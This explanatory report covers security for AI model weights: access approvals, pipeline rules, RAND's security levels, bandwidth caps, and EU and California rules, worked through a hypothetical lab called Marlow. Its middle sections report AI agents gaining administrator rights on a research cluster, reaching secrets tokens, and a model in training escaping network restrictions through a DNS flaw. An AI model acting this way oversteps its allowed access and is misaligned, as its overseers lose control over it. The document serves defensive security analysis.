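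However, staff connected to the research environment through a virtual private network (VPN), and a laptop on a VPN can count as part of the internal network. OpenAI doesn't say whether a laptop could download weights this way. Marlow can prevent such downloads by having its checkpoint store accept connections only from machines in the cluster.

OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic to any address not on an allowlist of approved destinations. This kind of egress control could have stopped the wfx-loot script from sending out what it stole.

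A common weakness of allowlists is that many companies share the same public cloud services, so a thief may be able to send files to their own account at an approved address. Private links help because each one can lead to a single company's resource instead of the whole service. OpenAI used them widely, which also kept its allowlist short.

The other weakness is an indirect route out of the network. Suppose Marlow's training machines can reach only an internal log collector, but the collector forwards logs to an outside vendor. Anyone who takes over the collector then has a way out, even though the training machines' allowlist still looks strict.

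### A request through AccessManager

AccessManager is a service that OpenAI built to handle requests for access. Suppose a researcher there wants to compare two checkpoints of an unreleased model. As OpenAI describes the service, her request would go through these steps:

1. She searches AccessManager for the storage that contains the checkpoints.
2. A language model, which was GPT-4 in 2024, suggests roles that would give her access to it.
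3. She checks the suggestions and requests one of the roles.
4. AccessManager applies the policy for that role, which determines who can approve the request.
5. Because the storage contains weights, the policy requires multi-party approval. The approvers can also catch a role that is broader than she needs.
6. She receives the role for a set period, and loses it at the end unless it is renewed.

A researcher who can't find the right role among hundreds will usually ask for a general one, such as Marlow's research role, which gives access to every checkpoint. This is a common cause of excessive access, and the language model addresses it by suggesting a role. The model can't grant access itself, so a bad suggestion does no harm if someone notices it before approving the request. But an approver may assume the suggestion is right, so the request should also list everything else the role gives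 access to.

The policy determines who can approve a request, so a thief using a researcher's account cannot choose a careless colleague to approve it. The thief can still use any access the researcher already has. An insider with a plausible reason will probably get approval, but the request leaves a record of who asked for the weights and who approved.

### Expiring grants at Marlow

Marlow could use the same approach for its 60 researchers. The approvers and periods below are invented, and they build on the reviewed service and the small test models from the previous section.

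| What the researcher wants to do | Who approves | How long the grant lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a small test model | Her team lead | 90 days |
| Send prompts to the large model through the reviewed service | The owner of the training run | 30 days |
| Run reviewed code on one checkpoint of the large model | The run's owner and the code's reviewer | 8 hours |
| Run unreviewed code on the large model in an emergency | Someone from the security team | 1 hour |

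The grant lets her start a job. Before giving the job its own token, the broker checks that her grant is active.

In the earlier estimate, Marlow's researchers need to run newly reviewed code on the large model 12 times a day. Eight-hour grants would give them 96 hours of access a day in total, compared with 1,440 hours (60 × 24) if 60 people had standing access. A thief who takes over one researcher's session at a random moment therefore has about a 1 in 15 chance of finding an active grant, and that grant covers only one checkpoint.

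A thief who can wait has a better chance. Each researcher gets an eight-hour grant about once every five working days, so malware that stays on her laptop may only have to wait a week for one. Eight hours is also long enough to copy the weights 18 times at 10 gigabits per second. Like short sessions, expiring grants mainly protect against old credentials and forgotten accounts.

Renewal is the part of expiring access most likely to weaken over time. OpenAI doesn't say how long its grants last or whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the original request. If renewal takes one click, people will keep renewing, and the grant will in effect become standing access. Marlow should treat any renewal that involves the large model's weights as a new request.

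### The pipeline rules

AccessManager controls what people can request. OpenAI also had to prevent them from getting the same access through a pipeline, and it restricted the pipelines that build and test its research infrastructure in four ways:

| OpenAI's rule | Theft that the rule is meant to prevent | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Only certain people can create, open or trigger an infrastructure pipeline | A thief with an ordinary developer's token runs a pipeline to extract its secrets | GhostAction, and the intruder in the Nx case |
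| Only certain people can reach the runners | An intruder waits on a machine and copies credentials from later jobs | PyTorch |
| Merging code into the deployment branch takes multi-party approval | Someone with one stolen account changes the infrastructure code to give that account access to weights | wfx-loot, which pushed commits from stolen accounts |
| The pipeline enforces the declared configuration on every change | An intruder alters a permission by hand and keeps using it for months | wfx-loot's changes to AWS trust policies |

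The last rule depends on infrastructure as code, in which engineers write the settings for machines, networks and permissions in files, and a pipeline makes the real systems match. If an intruder loosens a setting directly in the cloud, the next run of the pipeline should restore it.

The enforcement check runs when the infrastructure changes, which at OpenAI usually happened several times a day. If Marlow made four evenly spaced changes a day, an intruder's alteration could last up to six hours, long enough to copy the weights 13 times. Over a weekend without changes it could last for days, so Marlow should also run the check on a timer.

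Many tools of this kind compare only the resources listed in their files. They would correct an altered role but overlook a new one, such as the administrator role in the Nx case. OpenAI doesn't say whether its pipeline checks for undeclared resources. Marlow's pipeline should check for them and raise an alert for any undeclared role.

This pipeline presumably needs very broad rights, like the one that could apply Marlow's GitHub settings, so the first two rules matter more than they appear to. Someone who controls a runner during an enforcement job may be able to use that job's credentials without merging any code.

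The rules apply to infrastructure code. OpenAI doesn't say that researchers' own training code needs approval, so a researcher with a valid grant might be able to run unreviewed code on the weights. Google's provenance check addresses that gap for ordinary software.

### The July 2026 incident and the August changes

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents under evaluation gained administrator rights on a research cluster and reached tokens for its secrets store, cloud identity service and CI platform, according to OpenAI's technical report. The report does not mention any theft of weights.

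The 2024 design depends on all three services. AccessManager's approvals are useful only if people can't get access without them, and an intruder who can edit cloud permissions directly can bypass them. The same is true of Marlow's broker. A lab therefore has to protect the systems behind the approval process at least as well as the process itself.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a set of security changes on August 18. The technical report added detail later that month:

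- **Isolation.** Untrusted code, including any code that a model writes, has to run in a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. For high-risk code, this means a virtual machine.
- **Networks.** Taking over one job or service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. High-risk jobs have two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop jobs from changing their own network limits.
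- **Shared services.** OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing those that high-risk jobs still use. This deals with indirect routes like the one through Marlow's log collector.
- **Standing privileges.** OpenAI says it reduced them, but not by how much or for whom.

These changes are meant to contain AI models, but most would also hinder a human thief running code in the cluster, who would have to get 2 TB of data past the same restrictions. Apart from the reduction in standing privileges, they would do less against a thief using a researcher's account and a valid access grant.

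OpenAI also stopped work that did not meet its new requirements. Right after the incident, it paused jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the largest run had restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

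The pauses are better evidence of commitment than the list of controls, because delaying a frontier training run costs far more than writing a list. However, the pauses don't show that the new controls work.

To secure the weights of the models involved, OpenAI also moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family still running. Finding it took almost a week, even though the company was looking for copies of a particular model and its leadership was watching. A lab can't revoke access to a checkpoint it has lost track of, so Marlow should keep a central list of checkpoints and their locations.

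### What happened to the approved connections

Within weeks, on September 20, a model in training got around the network restrictions through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its frontier training again and resumed on October 1, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). By then, the company had replaced live internet access for frontier models in training with a stored copy of part of the web.

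OpenAI kept a few outside connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company had its own AI agents attack these services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

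This is the most useful public evidence about allowlists at a frontier developer, partly because it is unflattering to the company. Any service on an allowlist may have a software flaw, so even a short list of routine services can give a model several ways out. In its September 29 guidelines, OpenAI recommended attacking every service a model could reach during training, including the stored copy of the web, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

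It isn't clear whether a lab can do without outside connections altogether. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that in October OpenAI considered complete isolation not yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing needed outside connections. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. The monitoring and testing connections may run over private links, or OpenAI may have found a way to remove them, but it hasn't said which.

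If Marlow has to keep a connection for logs and metrics, it should limit the connection's speed. At 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed used for the 27-minute figure, copying 2 TB takes about 18.5 days. That gives Marlow time to notice a steady stream of data that it can't account for from its logs. OpenAI's August plan similarly includes alerts for unusual volumes of traffic on approved connections. The limit has to apply to every route out of the cluster, because a thief could use any faster one instead.

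### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. The 2024 post introduces its list of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include", so it does not confirm that every one was in force. OpenAI deliberately withholds details of its detection controls. That is reasonable, since a thief could use the details to evade them, but it means outsiders cannot judge how quickly the company would notice a theft.

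OpenAI had a security consultancy test the research environment before the 2024 post, but disclosed neither the firm's name nor its findings. The 2026 incident received more outside scrutiny. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, and two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. Their work concerned the incident, so it provides little evidence of how well AccessManager or the approvals for weights perform. OpenAI has not published how many requests approvers refuse or how often people renew their access.

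The 2024 account is also partly out of date. OpenAI's undated job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that protects weights "across multiple cloud environments", whereas the 2024 design used only Azure. Each additional cloud has its own roles and private links, so a policy that AccessManager enforces on Azure may need separate work elsewhere.

Statements of intent deserve even less weight. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) said that the company was tightening access controls and separating sensitive environments more strongly. Three months later, the company's own agents had administrator rights on a research cluster. The work may have been real but unfinished, or aimed at human attackers. Either way, a developer's description of its controls can't substitute for testing them.

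### Flexibility and its price

Under OpenAI's 2024 design, if research needed something that a rule prohibited, OpenAI could relax the rule and add a compensating control, which is a substitute safeguard. OpenAI called this flexibility essential and said that infrastructure for frontier research has to change quickly.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had explained why weights are harder to protect than other valuable files. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep its keys on a device that never connects to the internet, but weights are useful only when loaded on machines that users or researchers can reach. Those machines and their credentials are therefore always open to attack. OpenAI proposed hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they reach an authorized processor, but acknowledged that the technology was still immature.

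Scale makes this harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays a September post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training draws on many tools and resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

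OpenAI's decision in October weakens the engineer's argument. Soon after he described how hard the environments were to protect, the company found a way to train frontier models without live internet access, although this required a pause in training and a large store of web pages. Adler's objection mostly still holds, because OpenAI cut off the models in training but has not said that it cut off its researchers. Researchers presumably still work from their offices, so someone who takes over a researcher's laptop may still have a route to the cluster.

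The argument against flexibility is that exceptions accumulate. Each may look harmless when a reviewer approves it, but an intruder needs only one that someone forgot. OpenAI similarly says in its report that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

The risk from an exception also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose Marlow approves two exceptions a week. If they never expire, 104 will be open after a year, and probably nobody will remember the reasons for all of them. If each lasts 30 days, about nine will be open at any time, few enough for the security team to review in one meeting. OpenAI put time limits on people's access in 2024 but doesn't say whether its exceptions also expire. Marlow's exceptions should expire, and any that affect the checkpoint store or its outgoing connections should need the same approvals as direct access to the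 weights.

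## RAND's security levels and the rules that require protection of weights

OpenAI chose the controls on its research clusters and decides which exceptions to allow. To judge those choices, an outsider needs to know which attackers they should stop, because defenses that keep out a criminal gang may fail against a foreign intelligence service. RAND (2024) offered a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each adds the measures needed against a stronger attacker:

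| Level | Attacker that the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year |
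| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

The GhostAction and wfx-loot campaigns spread across thousands of repositories, so they look like the attacks that SL2 covers. A Marlow researcher selling a checkpoint falls under SL3.

RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. For the top level, it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant to stop. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

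### How RAND derived the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies and six in national security. They then built the levels in four steps:

1. They sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. Four involve credentials: tricking people, cracking passwords, finding exposed credentials, and using limited access to gain more.
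3. The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company.
4. The researchers put each defense in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching attack.

For example, if amateurs score 1 on an attack and professionals score 2, the defense against it belongs in SL2. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a lab needs defenses against those eight only at SL4 or SL5.

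RAND's scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and RAND adjusted the lists of defenses after further consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The higher levels are therefore better read as informed proposals than as findings. RAND also warns that public evidence understates what states can do, because most of their operations never become public.

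### What changes from level 2 to level 5

Each level includes everything from the levels below it. The table gives the main additions that bear on training pipelines:

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** | Hardware security keys for any access to weights | Nobody has persistent access | Long random passwords and keys | No way to recover a lost key |
| **Approval** | Access only for relevant employees, with a record of each use | Two people approve sensitive code; several approve a full copy | About 24 hours for others to block a change to the code that reaches weights | Several people approve any data leaving the isolated network |
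| **Copies** | Researchers may make copies, if each one meets the same rules | A few central locations | Only in physically separate setups | Only in an isolated network or special tamperproof hardware |
| **Insiders** | Not covered | Background checks, and screening every six months for people with access | Integrity tests, and a program like the one for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works with the system alone |
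| **Build chain** | Secure development standards | An inventory of all software; suppliers as secure as the lab | SLSA Level 3 for all software, with a separate check of every dependency | Software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| **Independent layers** | No number given | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a lab like Marlow. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, and measures against insiders also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

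SL3 requires people to use weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND describes three kinds. The first offers only functions that the security team has vetted, like Marlow's reviewed service. The second runs any code but limits how much data comes out. The third is a room with no network connection, where people work freely but can't bring storage devices in or out. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models fit none of these, because they give the user full access to the weights.

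Marlow's service already refuses requests for parts of the weights, but vetting is still difficult because a function that lets users choose how to score the model's output can also leak them.

RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access: 100 for code with limited output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. Marlow's 60 researchers would fit within the first limit but not the second. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers, with some insisting on the low tens and others who thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

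Marlow's approvals, expiring grants and restricted store cover much of SL3, but not all of it. RAND recommends a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and machines that are not shared with other organizations. It also expects a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of all staff if that is more.

The requirement for two independent layers is harder to meet. RAND counts a layer only if it would still work if every other layer failed. Marlow's broker checks a researcher's grant, verifies the program's provenance and controls the decryption key. An intruder who took over the broker would defeat all three, so they count as one layer. A limit on outgoing data, enforced by separate equipment, could be the second layer.

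Most of RAND's credential measures cover people's passwords, devices and security keys. SL2 also expects the security team to track which services and processes have access and to remove unneeded permissions. But a lab would have to decide for itself how to apply this to a runner or a workflow token, the routes attackers used at PyTorch and in the Nx case.

### Work on level 5 since 2024

In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs had just finished SL2 or were moving into SL3, and that a few had begun SL4. She is well placed to judge because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with the labs, but no lab had published its level.

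In March 2026, the task force published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

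Its design has an outer network with no connection to the outside world, and inside that, sealed areas called weight enclaves. Training and any other work that touches the weights takes place in an enclave. The rules there go further than Marlow's:

- Only tested and signed code can run. The draft bans interactive coding, so a researcher could not open a notebook in an enclave.
- Two people must authorize any operation on weights, and at least one must hold the highest of five internal clearances.
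- Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls the software.
- Each enclave occupies one building and has no direct network link to another. Staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted disks.

To move its 2 TB model to a second site under these rules, Marlow would have to transport it physically. That is inconvenient for a finished model, but it may rule out a single training run spread across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a state.

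They also point out that today's chips can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Marlow's reviewed service has the same problem.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies won't pay for Security Level 5 (SL5) by themselves. His reasons are that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. He proposes that the US government study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small prototypes and then help construct full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The prototypes would run finished models but not train them.

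Model weights are easier to protect during inference than during training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that builders could make very secure inference sites today with proven technology, as long as users accept fixed software and limited connections. Fixed software is hard to use on a training cluster because engineers change the code throughout a run.

Protecting the weights does not protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to research findings, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data works for weights because they are so large, but it doesn't protect an idea that fits in an email.

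### Anthropic: two-party control and ASL-3

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published a year before RAND's levels, called for two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. OpenAI's AccessManager works in much the same way.

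Anthropic argued that even small labs could do this, and that governments could make it a condition of their contracts. At the time, the company was still introducing the controls itself. The proposal concerned people's access, so a pipeline account with permanent administrator rights could satisfy its wording, although the secure build practices recommended in the same post would address some of that risk.

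In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its announcement, described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, a rule that staff computers can run only approved programs, and limits on outbound bandwidth from where weights are stored.

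ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers, despite their similar names. SL3 includes insiders. Shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 did not have to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic still had controls against them, such as two-party authorization, but it did not claim that these controls would stop an employee with that kind of access.

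### How much time a bandwidth cap buys

Anthropic's reasoning was that weights are large, so a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice a theft. It did not publish the speed. Suppose Marlow caps all outgoing traffic from its cluster at 100 megabits per second:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ (100 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

Sending Marlow's full 2 TB model at 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes, but a thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, which would shrink Marlow's model to 0.5 TB. An intruder who controlled the training machines could round the weights before sending them out. Part of a model may also be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth of the file's size, which for Marlow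 means at most 0.2 TB.

| Cap on all outgoing traffic | Full file (2 TB) | Rounded copy (0.5 TB) | RAND's cautious size (0.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's suggestion for SL4, where no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size can leave in a year.

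A lab can choose its cap by working backward from how long it takes to detect an intruder:

maximum cap = effective size of the weights ÷ time to detect a theft.

The company in the Nx case took three days to detect the intruder. If Marlow took as long, it would need a cap of about 6 megabits per second to keep a thief from finishing the 0.2 TB copy. Faster detection would allow a looser cap. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, although many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

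RAND's experts also argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them very useful and nearly free, while others thought they would seriously disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

Both views may be right, for different uses. A training cluster mostly sends out logs and short text answers, which fit through a slow connection. A public service with a million customers who each receive 1,000 characters a day sends out about 365 gigabytes a year, more than three times RAND's SL4 limit for a 2 TB model. A lab that serves customers from the same site as its training run would have to raise the cap on outgoing data for both, so it should use separate sites.

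Even a strict cap offers no protection against someone who walks out with a disk.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law doesn't define "adequate". Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

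The code's chapter on safety and security starts with an outcome. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. An appendix then lists specific controls for weights that the company has not released:

- a registry of every device and location that holds them
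- encryption in storage and in transit
- explicit authorization for each person and program with access, backed by multi-factor authentication and reviewed at least every six months
- security reviews of the software that can reach the weights
- interfaces that resist copying, for example by limiting output

A company can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The registry would have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the company needed almost a week to find a checkpoint that was still running.

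California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

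SB 53 doesn't require any particular security control. If Marlow published a framework that let all 60 researchers read every checkpoint at any time, the framework would accurately describe Marlow's practice, and the law would not require the company to do better. Pressure to improve would have to come from customers, investors or journalists who read the framework.

| | Specific controls for weights | What the developer decides or describes |
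|---|---|---|
| AI Act | None | How to reach an "adequate" level of protection |
| EU code of practice | The list above, or equivalents | Which attackers its defenses should stop, beyond the minimum |
| SB 53 | None | All of its security practices, which it must publish and follow |

The two systems also have different rules for reporting a theft. Under the European code, a company reports a serious security breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A quiet theft might never meet that condition, or might meet it only years later.

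The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information matters more for weights than for most subjects, because a company can give a regulator security details that it could not safely publish.

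### Specific controls or outcomes

Regulators and labs disagree about how detailed such rules should be. The argument for specific controls is that an auditor can check them, for example by confirming whether Marlow requires a second person's approval to copy weights. RAND adds that companies that define their own needs can reach very different conclusions about what is secure enough, which is a problem when the public shares the harm.

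Nevo gives examples from the labs' published policies as of around mid-2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely.

The argument against specific rules is that they go out of date and can distract a company from its real weaknesses. RAND offers its lists as a guide, not a standard that labs must comply with. For example, one of its SL5 limits allows no more than 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month, and at that rate a 2 TB model takes 40 months to copy. If developers learn to fit the same abilities into 200 gigabytes, a thief who could use the whole allowance would need only four months.

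A rule can also be precise and miss the point, like a one-hour limit on credentials when copying the model takes 27 minutes.

Rules about outcomes avoid both problems. A requirement to stop criminal syndicates and insiders will mean the same thing in five years, and the lab can choose new methods as technology changes. But nobody can easily prove that a lab has met the requirement. If a year passes without a known theft, the defenses might have worked, but it's also possible that nobody tried to steal the weights or that nobody noticed a theft.

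Some rules combine the advantages of both. RAND's SL4 cap is a percentage of the model's size, so the permitted speed changes with the model. RAND also suggests placing a program inside the protected network that continually tries to send data out. This tests an outcome and produces a result that an auditor can read. It covers only the routes the program tries, so RAND also wants people to look for others.

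The European code seems the better model for protecting weights, because it lists minimum measures but allows substitutes. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether each substitute achieves the same objective, which takes security expertise that regulators may struggle to hire. SB 53 is easier to enforce but achieves less, because a developer with low standards can comply by meeting them.

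### What an outsider can check

The public can check very little beyond what a lab chooses to publish. SB 53 lets a company remove details if publishing them would weaken its security, as long as it explains what type of information it removed and why. This is sensible, but the removed details may be the ones a reader most needs to compare two labs.

| Question about a lab | Who could answer it |
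|---|---|
| Has it published a policy for protecting weights? | Anyone |
| Does the policy name attackers and specific controls? | Anyone, unless the lab has removed those parts |
| How many people can read the weights, and how many copies exist? | The lab, or a regulator that demands its records |
| Does approval really require a second person? | An auditor who can try to get around it |
| Does the bandwidth cap hold? | An auditor who can run a test inside the cluster |
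| Has anyone already stolen the weights? | Possibly nobody |

Auditors also lack an agreed standard to test against. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research group IAPS that drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. Work to address this has since begun. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines the threats to these sites and the gaps in their security. Its public comment period closed on September 25. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) listed talks on a standard for RAND's SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centers.

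SL3 is probably the most useful level to start with. The experts mostly agreed on what it should contain, and it covers the criminals and insiders that companies following the European code already have to plan for. An auditor could also test compliance with an SL3 standard by using an ordinary researcher's credentials to try to copy a checkpoint out of the cluster, then reporting how far the attempt got before anyone noticed.
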